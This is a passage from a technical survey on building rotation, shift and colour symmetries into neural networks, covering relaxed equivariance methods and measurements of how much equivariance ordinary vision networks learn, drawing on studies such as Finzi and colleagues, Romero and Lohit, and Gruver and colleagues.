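where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, and no rotation changes those. The network thus needs to learn only one simple matrix to make its scores invariant. This may be part of the reason why unconstrained transformers do well on molecules, and it is a reason not to expect the same for every symmetry.

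In the same experiments, the learned invariance extended to some transformations larger than those in training. Schlesinger and colleagues emphasise that nothing guarantees this, and they cite earlier work that linked errors on inputs further from the training data to symmetry the networks had not learned. A small average error on familiar inputs is not enough when a result must never depend on orientation.

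### Slow equivariant layers

Elesedy and Zaidi's result implies that departing from a true symmetry can only add to the error, but removing the constraint may still help, for example by making the network faster. The processors used for AI are very fast at large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a transformer's computation. Equivariant networks for molecules often combine features through specialised products that run less efficiently on the same hardware. For the same time or money, an unconstrained network can therefore be larger or train on more examples, which may outweigh what it loses by having to learn the symmetry.

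Wang and colleagues timed their model against Torsional Diffusion on a single graphics processor. With 5 denoising steps, their model matched or beat Torsional Diffusion with 50, and took less time. They attribute the difference partly to the computation that equivariant operations require, though the two models differ in many other ways. They also list the amount of computation their own model needs as a weakness.

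This argument depends more on current hardware and software than on symmetry itself. For example, the mirror-symmetric layers of Bökman and colleagues need fewer multiplications than ordinary layers.

### False minima

The constraint may also make good weights harder to find. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error. It can get stuck in a false minimum, where every small change increases the loss even though much better weights exist. Xie and Smidt (2025) prove in *A Tale of Two Symmetries* that weight tying can create false minima.

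Their simplest example has three inputs whose order doesn't matter, connected to three hidden neurons whose responses the network adds up. Equivariance leaves two free weights, a and b:

```
 a  b  b
 b  a  b
 b  b  a
```

If a = b, the three neurons are identical. Each training step then changes them in the same way, so they remain identical. If we plot a against b, the line a = b is therefore a barrier that gradual training can't cross. A network that starts with a smaller than b will never reach a solution in which a is larger. (For this to hold exactly, one has to rescale the weights, because b occurs twice as often as a. Without rescaling, the barrier is curved but still there.)

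An unconstrained network has such barriers too, but they do no harm. Swapping two hidden neurons doesn't change the output, so every good solution on one side of a barrier has an equally good copy on the other. In the tied network, swapping two neurons generally breaks the required pattern of a's and b's. That rules out the copy, so one side of the barrier may have no good solution.

Xie and Smidt tested this with a "teacher" network that had random weights and a "student" of the same design that learned from the teacher's outputs, so a perfect solution always existed. They gave the student the correct values for all other weights and trained only a and b, from many starting points. The student matched the teacher when it started in one region but got stuck when it started in the other. When they untied the weights of a stuck student and continued training, the loss fell again and the student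 reached a perfect solution. It lost equivariance along the way but regained it by the end, with the teacher's neurons in a different order, as if rows had been exchanged in the table above.

The experiment is very small, and Xie and Smidt say that removing the constraint helps only sometimes and that they don't yet understand when. They also don't know how to extend the analysis to the specialised products used in many molecular networks. The proof that a second minimum must exist requires a barrier with exactly one dimension fewer than the space of weights, like a line in a plane. If the layer reads two groups of three inputs, it has two pairs of weights, and the neurons are identical only if a = b in both pairs. The weights that meet this condition form a two-dimensional set in a four-dimensional space, so training can go around it, as one can walk around a pole. Layers in practical networks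 read many features, so the proof does not show that they have false minima of this kind.

For larger networks, the evidence is less direct. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues, 2026) added unconstrained parts to an equivariant network that classifies three-dimensional shapes, and let training adjust how much those parts contributed. On rotated shapes, accuracy rose from 68% to 80%. If the data are fully symmetric, the method provably phases out the unconstrained parts by the end of training, under some assumptions about how training converges. This fits the idea that the constraint hinders training but does no harm in the finished network, although the additional weights may also have helped in other ways. Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues also report better results than earlier methods on GEOM-DRUGS, the dataset on which the conformer model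 did so well without built-in rotation symmetry.

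## The case for building symmetries in only part of the way

Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues add unconstrained parts to an equivariant network, but these parts are guaranteed to fade out only if the data are fully symmetric. Photographs are not, because people mostly hold the camera upright and the sky is above the ground. A photograph's orientation therefore carries information about what it shows, which a network that must treat all orientations alike cannot use. According to the middle view, designers should impose a symmetry only to the extent that the data have it, and the right amount may differ between datasets and between layers.

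### Sixes and nines

A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a classifier that is invariant to rotation has to give both digits the same label. Romero and Lohit (2021) tested this in *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* by rotating handwritten 6s by random angles. The networks had to label a digit "6" if it was rotated by up to 90° in either direction and "9" if it was rotated further. A network with full rotation symmetry was right 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, while a network that could adjust its symmetry was right every time.

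Shift invariance can cause the same problem. In *Learning Layer-wise Equivariances Automatically using Gradients*, van der Ouderaa, Immer and van der Wilk (2023) placed digits in one of four quadrants of an image and tested whether networks could identify both the digit and the quadrant. A strictly shift-invariant convolutional network got only 24.68% right, because it could recognise the digit nearly every time but had to guess which of the four quadrants it was in. A fully connected network reached 95.10%, and a network with adjustable symmetry reached 99.00%. Elesedy and Zaidi's result that departing from the symmetry can only add to the error doesn't apply to such tasks, because it assumes that the right answer is invariant.

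Only the invariant output makes these tasks unsolvable. The equivariant layers before it still encode the orientation, so one could replace just the final pooling with an ordinary layer that reads each orientation separately. Romero and Lohit agree that this would solve the digit task, but it was less accurate on photographs than adjusting the symmetry in every layer. With rotations and mirroring as the starting symmetry, the accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 87.43% and 90.12%, respectively.

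Full symmetry does less harm with most photographs than with the digits. A fully symmetric network can still label an upside-down elephant correctly, because turning the image doesn't change what it shows. However, the network has to devote part of its capacity to views that rarely occur, and it can't use the usual upright pose as a clue.

### An equivariant layer plus an unconstrained one

Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, proposed a simple way to relax a symmetry. They replace each layer with a sum

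A(x) + B(x),

where A is equivariant and B is an ordinary layer without the weight tying. By itself, this sum can compute anything that B can. The preference for symmetry comes from a penalty on the weights during training,

‖A‖² / 2σ_a² + ‖B‖² / 2σ_b²,

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared weights in A. As *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023) explains, σ_b is normally much smaller than σ_a, which makes B's weights expensive and keeps its role minor.

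Suppose the symmetry requires two weights to be equal, but the values that best fit the data are 5 and 3. Finzi and colleagues mostly used σ_a² = 100,000 and σ_b² = 1. With these settings, if B supplies both weights alone, the penalty is (25 + 9)/2 = 17. If A supplies 4 and 4, for a penalty of 0.00016, B has to add only +1 and −1, for a penalty of 1. Training therefore tends to use B only for what A can't represent. If the best-fitting weights are equal, B stays close to zero.

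Finzi and colleagues tested this on simulated physical systems, including a double pendulum. When the symmetry was exact, the relaxed network matched the strictly equivariant one. When they added wind, which made the symmetry approximate, the relaxed network outperformed both the equivariant network and an ordinary one. When they built in the wrong symmetry, the equivariant network failed and the relaxed one did as well as the ordinary one.

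They also applied the method to shifts, with a convolution as A and a fully connected layer as B. On CIFAR-10, the fully connected network had an error of 37.61% and the convolutional network 12.03%. The relaxed network, which was biased toward convolution but not restricted to it, did nearly as well as the convolutional one, with an error of 12.62%.

Finzi and colleagues call their method a safe choice when the symmetry of the data is uncertain. This is mostly right, with exceptions. When they trained networks to predict the movements of simulated robots, the relaxed network did better than an ordinary one on a swimming robot but worse on a four-legged one. In a separate experiment, where networks controlled the robots, using the relaxed network made training unstable on a humanoid.

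### A learned range of angles

Romero and Lohit keep the weights tied and limit the range of orientations instead. Each layer learns an angle θ and computes maps only for orientations between −θ and θ. At θ = 180° the layer has full rotation symmetry, and at θ = 0° it has none. For values in between, a small turn of the image moves most of the activity to other maps within the range, but a large turn moves it out of the range, so later layers can tell the turned image from the original.

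Such a range is not a group, because a 60° turn is within ±90° but two of them make a 120° turn, which is outside it. The layer is therefore only approximately equivariant, even to small turns.

In one experiment, Romero and Lohit used a network with 13 layers and up to eight sampled orientations per layer:

| Symmetry built in | Rotated MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| shifts only | 96.90% | 91.21% | 67.14% |
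| shifts and all rotations | 98.54% | 90.55% | 67.70% |
| shifts and a learned range of rotations | 98.77% | 91.99% | 70.80% |

On rotated digits, full rotation symmetry worked about as well as a learned range of rotations. On two datasets of photographs, the learned range improved accuracy, while full symmetry helped little or did harm. With only two or four sampled orientations, full symmetry was less accurate than shift symmetry alone on both datasets. However, Cohen and Welling found that building in quarter-turn symmetry improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, so full symmetry does not always hurt on upright photographs.

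### Relaxation set by the data

Both methods leave open how each layer should settle on the right amount of symmetry. The method that Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues published in February 2026 ties the amount to the asymmetry of the data. Each layer has the form

f(z) = β·f_eq(z) + Σᵢ αᵢ·fᵢ(z),

where z is the layer's input, f_eq is equivariant and the fᵢ are unconstrained. The weights β and αᵢ change during training.

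To set them, a small learned function r gives a score to each pair of a layer input z and the correct output y. The method compares this score with the mean score of a few transformed copies:

r(z, y) − mean of r(g·z, g·y).

For rotations in three dimensions, two choices of g are enough, because combinations of the two can come arbitrarily close to any rotation. The method keeps a running average of these differences and calculates β and the αᵢ from it. If transformed pairs are as common in the data as the originals, the differences average out to zero, so the αᵢ go to zero and β goes to 1. In general, the proof shows that each αᵢ is at most a multiple of the distance between the distribution of the pairs and a fully symmetric version of it. Because this is only an upper limit, a layer can relax its symmetry when the data are asymmetric, but it doesn't have to.

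The clearest test compares the randomly rotated three-dimensional shapes described earlier, from a dataset called ModelNet40, with the same shapes all aligned the same way:

| Network | Random orientations | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| strictly equivariant | 68% | 68% |
| with unconstrained terms added, as in Finzi and colleagues | 77% | 89% |
| with relaxation set by the data | 80% | 90% |

The strictly equivariant network gained nothing from the alignment because it can't use that information, while the relaxed network gained ten points. On randomly oriented shapes, the αᵢ fell to nearly zero in every layer, but on aligned shapes some layers kept their unconstrained terms. Simply adding unconstrained terms achieved most of the improvement, so allowing some relaxation mattered more than carefully setting the amount.

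Results on other tasks follow a similar pattern. In predicting a running person's movements from motion capture, the error fell from 33.9 for the equivariant network to 22.6, but an earlier relaxation method had already reached 23.8. For five charged particles, a fully symmetric problem, the error was 3.7, compared with 3.8 for the next best methods.

On GEOM-DRUGS, the dataset of drug-like molecules, Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues relaxed an equivariant model that also exists in an unconstrained version:

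| Version | Known conformers that the model found | Generated conformers that match a known one |
|---|---|---|
| equivariant | 80.8% | 75.3% |
| relaxed | 80.6% | 76.1% |
| unconstrained | 79.9% | 76.5% |

The relaxed version ranks in the middle on both measures. It has the best combined score, but it beats the unconstrained version by only about a tenth of a point. None of these tests used photographs.

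### Which layers need the symmetry

In a photograph of a face, the edges lie at every angle, but the face as a whole is usually upright. Romero and Lohit use this example to argue that early layers, which detect edges, need full rotation symmetry, while later layers need only part of it. According to Finzi and colleagues, Weiler and Cesa had earlier got their best results on two sets of upright photographs by choosing the symmetry groups by hand and making them progressively smaller in later layers.

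van der Ouderaa and colleagues let the data decide. They used the sum of a convolution and an unconstrained layer, with a separate σ for each layer of the network. On CIFAR-10, most layers became convolutional, and the exceptions were always at the end of the network, where many hand-designed networks also have fully connected layers.

They then added a third term, a group convolution for quarter-turns, and estimated how many weights each term effectively used. On CIFAR-10, the rotation-symmetric term's share of these weights averaged 56% but ranged from 0 to 100% across layers. On randomly rotated CIFAR-10 images, the average was 82% and no layer had less than 58%. The results support using a different amount of rotation symmetry in each layer for upright photographs and more of it throughout for rotated ones.

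In Romero and Lohit's networks, the range of angles often narrowed in the middle layers and returned to the full circle in later ones. A later layer can't restore a symmetry that an earlier one has broken, so the wider range must serve another purpose. Romero and Lohit suggest the network uses the additional maps for features that depend on orientation. When they forced the range to shrink with depth, accuracy was slightly lower.

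Olah and colleagues suggest another guide, the symmetries that form naturally in each layer of an ordinary network. For InceptionV1, this would mean building in rotation and hue symmetry in early layers and left-right mirroring in the middle ones. They did not test the idea, and the equivariant network they trained had only rotation built in. A symmetry's absence from a layer is hard to interpret, because the symmetry may be useless at that depth or the network may have seen too little data to learn it. Symmetries that form reliably on their own may also be the ones that improve accuracy least when built in.

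### Colour symmetry in the early layers

*Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) cites the families found by Olah and colleagues as a reason to build in colour symmetry, especially in the first layers. It treats a change of hue as a rotation of the three numbers (red, green, blue) around the line of greys, where all three are equal. A rotation of 120° moves each number to the next colour's place, which turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red. The networks apply every first-layer filter in three versions, 120° apart, and later equivariant layers tie their weights in the same way as a group convolution for rotations.

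Sharing what a network learns about shape across colours helps when some combinations of shape and colour are rare. In one test, networks had to identify both a digit and its colour, and some of the 30 combinations had few training examples. The colour-equivariant network got 91.35% right, compared with 71.59% for an ordinary one. Networks that ignored hue got less than 30% because they could not identify the colour.

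For photographs, Lengyel and colleagues built the symmetry into the first few of the four stages of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and kept the number of weights roughly constant. These are the results on ImageNet:

| Stages with colour symmetry | Accuracy | Accuracy on hue-shifted images | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.71% | 54.72% | 3.59 billion |
| 1 | 70.05% | 63.02% | 5.66 billion |
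| 2 | 70.02% | 62.26% | 7.37 billion |
| 3 | 69.35% | 60.95% | 8.80 billion |
| 4 | 66.85% | 56.90% | 10.32 billion |

Building the symmetry into one or two stages worked best, which is consistent with the hue families found in the early layers of InceptionV1. The gain of 0.3 points on normal images is too small to mean much without repeated runs, but the loss of almost three points with four stages is substantial.

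The reason for the loss is less clear. It may be mainly that the fully equivariant network is narrower, since keeping three copies of every feature through all four stages meant reducing its width from 64 to 55 to hold the number of weights steady. Lengyel and colleagues say that partial versions leave later layers free to learn features for particular colours, but these versions pool over the three hues after the last equivariant stage, so the later layers receive less colour information.

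The best number of stages also depended on the dataset. On photographs of flowers, with random colour changes in training, four stages gave 74.17%, two gave 71.72% and none gave 68.75%. Lengyel and colleagues measured how strongly neurons in an ordinary network trained on each dataset preferred particular colours, and found that datasets with stronger preferences benefited from colour symmetry up to later stages. This is close to what Olah and colleagues propose, because a measurement on an ordinary network indicates how far to build a symmetry in. However, colour preference is not the same as a family of recoloured features.

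Augmentation provided most of the robustness using fewer resources. With random colour changes in training, the ordinary network reached 67.10% accuracy on hue-shifted ImageNet images, and the version with one equivariant stage reached 68.85%.

### Cost, tuning and inexact copies

A relaxed layer gives up some of the savings from weight tying. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of van der Ouderaa and colleagues, the convolutional network had 0.3 million weights, and adding fully connected terms increased this to 133.9 million. Splitting each large table of weights into two smaller ones reduced the total to 1.8 million, still six times the convolutional network's. Romero and Lohit's method avoids this problem because a narrower range of angles requires fewer maps. They report that it reduces running time and memory by a factor of up to 2.5 compared with full rotation symmetry.

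Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues remove terms with a weight below 0.01 after training. On ModelNet40, this leaves 2 million weights for randomly oriented shapes and 4.5 million for aligned ones. It does not reduce the compute needed for training itself.

Relaxing the constraint also adds settings to choose. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) describes a version of the residual pathway method as tunable but "not a free lunch". Choosing the setting that best fits the training data doesn't work, because loosening the constraint never makes that fit worse. Finzi and colleagues found that the exact values hardly matter as long as σ_a is large enough, but they checked this on only one simulated system.

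Van der Ouderaa and colleagues take a more general approach. They choose each σ by estimating how probable the training data are on average over all the weights that the setting allows. Unneeded freedom lowers this average, because most of the extra weights it allows fit the data badly. For the network with 133.9 million weights, choosing σ this way raised accuracy from 76.93% to 83.32%, though the purely convolutional network still did slightly better, at 84.07%. The designer also has to supply a list of candidate symmetries.

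The other methods need less tuning, but still some. Romero and Lohit's method needs no additional penalty, but training was unstable for discrete groups, such as mirroring, so they used a learning rate ten times lower for that part. Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues still tune one setting, which controls how quickly the running average settles, by trying powers of ten.

Relaxation brings back the problem of natural families for someone who wants to read the network, because a relaxed layer allows small exceptions among the copies. The method of Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues removes these exceptions when the data are fully symmetric, but this doesn't help with photographs. A design like that of Lengyel and colleagues, which imposes strict symmetry in some layers and none in the others, keeps the copies in the strict layers exact, apart from small errors at extreme colours.

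The residual pathway method could also make exceptions easier to find, because it stores most of the symmetric part in A and all departures from it in B. Someone studying the network could examine the templates in A and then look for the largest departures in B. An ordinary network mixes the two in the same weights.

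## How much symmetry unconstrained networks learn

The benefit of building in a symmetry, fully or partly, depends on how much of it an ordinary network would have learned anyway. Olah and colleagues studied neurons one at a time, which doesn't measure this. Several groups have tried to measure it, and their results seem at first to conflict. For example, vision transformers seem to learn as much equivariance as convolutional networks by one measure and less by another.

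Every measure starts from the equation f(g·x) = g·f(x). Researchers transform an image, run the network on both versions and compare the results. This is easy at the output of a classifier, where the answer should stay the same. In a hidden layer, they have to choose how g acts on the layer's output. When the image rotates, each neuron's map might rotate with it. The map might also move to another neuron's channel, as happens with the ten curve neurons of InceptionV1, or several maps might mix. If researchers choose the wrong action, a perfectly equivariant layer gets a bad score.

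### Fitting a map for each layer

Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*, let the data determine the rule. For a layer f and a transformation g, they look for a matrix M and a constant b such that

f(g·x) ≈ M·f(x) + b.

They fit M and b by gradient descent after the network has finished training, using the error of the whole network as the loss. A good map is therefore one that lets the later layers still classify the image correctly. For the four edge filters R, U, L and D and a quarter-turn, the right matrix turns the responses (r, u, l, d) into (d, r, u, l), which moves each response to the next slot. For an invariant layer, M would be the identity matrix, so the distance between M and the identity shows how far the layer is from being invariant. Lenc and Vedaldi used this to find out at which layers a network becomes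 invariant to certain geometric transformations.

*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) lists some drawbacks. The method covers only affine maps, it needs a separate optimisation, and the result is hard to interpret. A good fit also doesn't show that the layer contains rotated copies of its features. Suppose the layer multiplies the pixels by some invertible matrix A. Then

f(g·x) = A·g·x = (A·g·A⁻¹)·f(x),

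so M = A·g·A⁻¹ fits perfectly, even if A consists of random numbers and no two filters are alike. The map exists simply because the layer has kept all the information in the image. This satisfies the broad definition of equivariance, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to read ten neurons as copies of one.

### The Lie derivative

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, fix the rule in advance and consider very small transformations. Let g_t be a shift by a small distance t, or a rotation by a small angle t. They apply g_t to the image, run the network, undo the transformation on the output, and calculate how fast the result changes as t moves away from zero:

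Lf(x) = d/dt [ g_t⁻¹ · f(g_t·x) ] at t = 0.

This is the Lie derivative. If f is exactly equivariant, the expression in brackets equals f(x) for every t, so the derivative is zero. At the output of a classifier there is nothing to undo, and the derivative is just the rate at which the scores change. If shifting a photograph by a tenth of a pixel raises the score for "dog" by 0.02, the derivative for that score is about 0.2 per pixel. To summarise a whole network, Gruver and colleagues define the local equivariance error,

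LEE = mean of ‖Lf(x)‖² / (number of outputs),

where the mean runs over many images.

Derivatives follow the chain rule, which makes it possible to divide the error among the layers:

L(network) = Σᵢ Jᵢ·Lfᵢ.

Here Lfᵢ is the error that layer i introduces, and Jᵢ describes how much the later layers magnify or reduce it. In convolutional networks, much of the error under shifts came from the layers that reduce resolution and from the activation functions. In vision transformers, the largest share came from the first step, which cuts the image into patches, and the rest was spread evenly over the other nonlinear layers.

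An activation function that sets negative numbers to zero preserves the symmetry when the image shifts by whole pixels, as it does in a group convolution. It introduces error only when the image shifts by a fraction of a pixel, which Gruver and colleagues attribute to aliasing.

### Aliasing

A row of eight pixels can represent waves with up to four cycles. A faster wave produces the same eight numbers as a slower one, an effect called aliasing. Aliasing is also why wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards.

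A wave with seven cycles looks like a wave with one cycle when only eight pixels record it. If the pattern moves half a pixel to the right, this slow wave moves three and a half pixels to the left. That puts it four pixels, half its length, from where it should be, so all eight values have the wrong sign. If the pattern moves a whole pixel to the right, the slow wave moves seven pixels to the left, which on a repeating row of eight is the same as one to the right, so there is no error. Tests that shift images only by whole pixels therefore do not detect aliasing, as Gruver and colleagues point out.

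They also prove a formula for the size of the error. In one dimension, a wave with n cycles and strength H contributes an amount proportional to

H² · (Alias(n) − n)²,

where Alias(n) is the number of cycles the wave appears to have, with a minus sign if it appears to run backwards. With eight pixels, a wave with three cycles contributes nothing. A wave with seven cycles has Alias(7) = −1, and its factor is (−1 − 7)² = 64.

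Two kinds of operation in a network produce waves too fast for the pixel grid to represent. Halving the resolution lowers the limit, so some detail that fit before no longer does. Setting negative numbers to zero cuts off the lower half of a wave and leaves sharp corners, which add faster waves. On eight pixels, for example, a wave with three cycles gains a component with six, which then looks like a wave with two. Convolutional networks and transformers share many of these operations, so aliasing occurs in both.

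In ResNet-50, a common convolutional classifier, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Gruver and colleagues take this as evidence that aliasing is the main cause of error for all three. The argument is convincing for shifts, which convolution would handle correctly without aliasing. For rotations, the calculation assumes that every hidden map rotates with the image. If rotating the image moves activity from one curve neuron to a neighbouring one, the calculation counts this as an error in one layer, which a later layer has to cancel. The total error at the output is correct with or without this assumption, but its division among the layers depends on it.

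### Accuracy and unfamiliar images

Gruver and colleagues then measured equivariance in 410 pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and designs such as MLP-Mixer, which resembles a transformer but uses fully connected layers to pass information between patches. The more accurate a classifier was, the less its output changed under small shifts of the image. At the same accuracy, convolutional networks were not significantly more equivariant than the others, although convolution has shift symmetry built in. The results were similar for rotations and shears, and for two other measures that used shifts of up to ten pixels.

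Changes in training often lowered error more than changes in design. Blurring the feature maps before reducing their resolution, to prevent aliasing, lowered the error of ResNet-50, but larger models, more data and modern training methods lowered it more. One improved training recipe relied on Mixup, which blends two training images, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, though neither has an obvious connection to shifts.

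The link between equivariance and accuracy doesn't show that equivariance makes networks accurate, because more data, larger models and better training may improve both. High accuracy on photographs and their shifted copies also forces a classifier's output to be nearly invariant to those shifts, however its hidden layers behave. If a classifier is right on 95% of the photographs and 95% of the shifted copies, it must give the same answer for at least 90% of the pairs. If it is right on only 70% of each, it could give different answers for up to 60%.

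Learned equivariance was also weaker on test images than on training images, and weaker still on medical images of tissue and of the retina, which look quite unlike ImageNet. The gap on such images was similar for convolutional networks and transformers. Neither kind has rotation symmetry built in, so the comparison doesn't test how well group convolutions would hold up.

Learned invariance can come close to built-in invariance on familiar data. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on rotated MNIST, and it reached an error rate of 1.14%. This is half the 2.28% of Cohen and Welling's network, though a later equivariant design reached 0.68%. Pretraining gave the transformer an advantage unrelated to symmetry. Gruver and colleagues still recommend explicit constraints where a symmetry must hold exactly or extend to new kinds of data, as with the rotation of molecules.

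### Finding the best-matching channel

An invariant output says little about feature families, which are in the hidden layers. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, set out to replace inspection by eye with an automatic score for those layers. The paper grew out of a master's thesis, and Motyka (2022), in *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, defines two scores for a channel c and a transformation g:

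same channel: S( f_c(g·x), g·f_c(x) )

best match: the largest S( f_c(g·x), g·f_c′(x) ) over all channels c′

S is the similarity of two maps, from 0 to 1, and a layer's score is the average over its channels. A round blob filter scores well in the same-channel comparison, because turning the image only turns its map. The edge filters R, U, L and D score poorly in that comparison but get a perfect best-match score, because each one's map reappears in the next filter's channel. Bruintjes and colleagues call the same-channel score invariance and the best-match score equivariance. They checked both on small networks with hand-made filters, which got perfect scores as intended.

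Earlier studies had mostly used cosine similarity for S, which depends on the average activation as well as on the pattern. For example, the unrelated maps (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding 2 to every number leaves the patterns unchanged but raises their similarity to 0.96. Pearson correlation subtracts each map's average first and gives 0 in both cases. The problem also occurs in practice, because average activations differ from layer to layer. In a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between scores and the size of the activations was 0.63 for scores based on cosine similarity and 0.11 for scores based on Pearson correlation.

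The best-match score can show whether one layer or network has more rotated copies than another. It doesn't give the proportion of neurons that belong to a family, because the best of many candidates will look somewhat similar by chance, and several channels may share the same partner.

### Rotated digits, augmentation and width

Bruintjes and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on three versions of MNIST to see whether a network learns more rotated copies when its task involves rotation. They left out the digits 0, 1, 6 and 8, which look like themselves or like another digit when rotated. In the first version, the remaining six digits were upright. In the second, each digit was rotated by a random multiple of 90° but kept its label. The third used the same rotated digits, but the network had to identify both the digit and its orientation, giving 24 classes.

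The three versions gave nearly the same scores until late in the network. The scores fell with depth in all three, and rose again at the end only in the versions with rotated digits. In the early and middle layers, the best-match score was much higher than the same-channel score. The networks had therefore learned rotated copies of features in separate channels more than rotationally symmetric features.

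This agrees with the families in InceptionV1, which also formed in training on mostly upright images, and suggests that rotating the training data mostly affects how the last layers combine features. But without scores from an untrained network, it is hard to tell how much of the early equivariance comes from chance matches among the 20 channels.

To study data augmentation, Bruintjes and colleagues measured equivariance to shifts instead of rotations. They trained ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 with one augmentation method at a time. Random crops, which move the object within the frame, raised shift equivariance in the middle and later layers. So did RandAugment, which applies a random selection of changes to each image. Horizontal flips made no clear difference, and CutMix lowered shift equivariance in the middle layers. The same-channel and best-match scores were equal throughout, so the networks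 didn't use separate channels for separate positions.

Some of the imperfection in these scores comes from the pixel grid. If a hidden map has half the resolution of the image, shifting the image by five pixels should shift the map by two and a half. Motyka explains that the method rounds this down to two, so the scores dip at regular intervals as the shift grows. None of the augmentation methods removed the dips.

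Bruintjes and colleagues expected narrower networks to be more equivariant, because a network with few channels has to use them efficiently. They trained four versions of WideResNet-40 on CIFAR-10, with the number of channels multiplied by 1, 2, 4 or 8. The narrower versions had more shift equivariance in their hidden layers, but all four were about equally invariant at the output. Chance matches can't explain the result, because wider layers have more candidates for a match and so would score higher.

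But this experiment tested only shifts, which convolution already handles. It shows that wide networks depart further from the symmetry that convolution provides, perhaps because they have spare channels for features tied to a position. It doesn't show whether narrow networks also learn more rotated copies. They might learn fewer, since a narrow layer has no room for sixteen versions of the same curve.

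### Six ImageNet models

Bruintjes and colleagues also measured six pretrained ImageNet classifiers on 2,000 images. Four were convolutional (EfficientNet-B6, EfficientNet-B7, ResNeXt-101 and Inception-V3), and the other two were a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. To compare networks of different depths, they split the layers before the final pooling into early, middle and late groups, and measured the pooled features and the output separately.

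In the early and middle parts, the convolutional networks were more equivariant than the other two to both shifts and quarter-turns, although none of the six had rotation equivariance built in. In the early layers of all six networks, the best-match score for rotation was higher than the same-channel score. The difference was largest in ResNeXt-101 and Inception-V3. Inception-V3 is a successor of the network in which Olah and colleagues found their families.

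The vision transformer and the EfficientNets had the lowest rotation scores in their hidden layers, but their outputs were the most invariant to rotation. ResNeXt-101 and Inception-V3 had the highest hidden-layer scores and the least invariant outputs. A network can thus have many rotated features, and its output can still change when an image is rotated, perhaps because orientation is a useful clue in photographs.

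The paper also reports that ranking the six models by shift invariance at the output gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. For the layers before pooling, Motyka gives rank correlations with accuracy between 0.4 and 0.8 for shifts and around 0.1 for rotations. Bruintjes and colleagues see this as some evidence that equivariant hidden layers are beneficial, though they acknowledge that six models are few.

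The evidence is weak even for a correlation. Random rankings of six models give a rank correlation of at least 0.77, positive or negative, about one time in ten. The six models also differ in size, design and training, any of which could affect both accuracy and equivariance. Showing that equivariance improves accuracy would require changing equivariance while keeping everything else the same.

### Layers whose channels must stay in place

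Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, reached a more negative conclusion about hidden layers. They define the deviation of a network f from equivariance as the average of

m( f(g·x), g·f(x) )

over images x and transformations g, where m is a distance. (If several transformations should leave the output unchanged, they first average f over those.) For hidden layers, they assume that each channel's map turns with the image and stays in its own channel, and they base m on cosine similarity.

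Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten with built-in symmetry for 45° turns on randomly rotated digits, leaving out the 9s. All the networks identified over 98% of the test digits. As expected, the hidden layers of the equivariant networks were more equivariant. In both kinds of network, the equivariance of these layers changed little after a small jump at the start of training, but the final output and the features just before the classifier became more invariant as training went on. They conclude that ordinary networks don't achieve invariance through equivariant layers, at least not of this simple kind, and that the last layers produce most of the invariance.

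A small example from their paper shows how this is possible. The function (x + y)/2 doesn't change when x and y trade places. One can compute it in two steps, first turning (x, y) into (2x, y) and then turning a pair (a, b) into (a + 2b)/4. Neither step treats its two inputs alike, but the second makes up for the first. (Whether training nevertheless favours symmetric layers is a question for theorems.)

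The test's weak point is its assumption about channels. The edge filters R, U, L and D would fail, as would a perfect set of curve detectors, because their activity moves to another channel when the image turns. Kvinge and colleagues recognise this and made a preliminary check for rotated copies in AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, which they trained on digits. They took a kernel from one filter, turned it by multiples of 90° and looked for the most similar kernel among the layer's other filters. The distance to the nearest kernel was zero in a network with built-in rotation symmetry, but in ordinary networks it was above zero and hardly fell during training, with or without rotated examples.

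This is evidence against exact copies, but nobody claims that ordinary networks learn those. Approximate copies could also have a distance well above zero. The check compares only single grids of weights, while a filter in a hidden layer has one grid for every input channel. The result does suggest that training on digits adds few rotated copies to those that random weights contain by chance. Kvinge and colleagues say that their experiments don't rule out rotated copies and that the question needs more study.

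Which networks looked more invariant also depended on the distance measure. The features before the classifier were more invariant in the equivariant networks by Euclidean distance, but more invariant in the ordinary networks by cosine similarity. Both comparisons relate the spread among rotated copies of one image to the spread among different images. The equivariant networks kept rotated copies closer together, but the ordinary ones seem to have been better at moving different images apart.

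The ordinary networks kept some of their learned invariance on unfamiliar images, such as noisy digits, letters from other alphabets and grey photographs. Their features were far more invariant than those of untrained networks, and only a little less invariant than those of the equivariant ones. The untrained networks had the most invariant outputs, however, because they barely respond to the input. This invariance is as uninformative as that of PET's near-zero predictions. Kvinge and colleagues consider equivariant architectures the safer choice when invariance is critical and unfamiliar data are likely.

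### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each study measured:

| Study | Where | Transformations | Assumed response of a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenc and Vedaldi | single layers | geometric transformations | any affine map, fitted to the data |
| Gruver and colleagues | mainly the output | very small shifts, rotations and shears | each map moves with the image |
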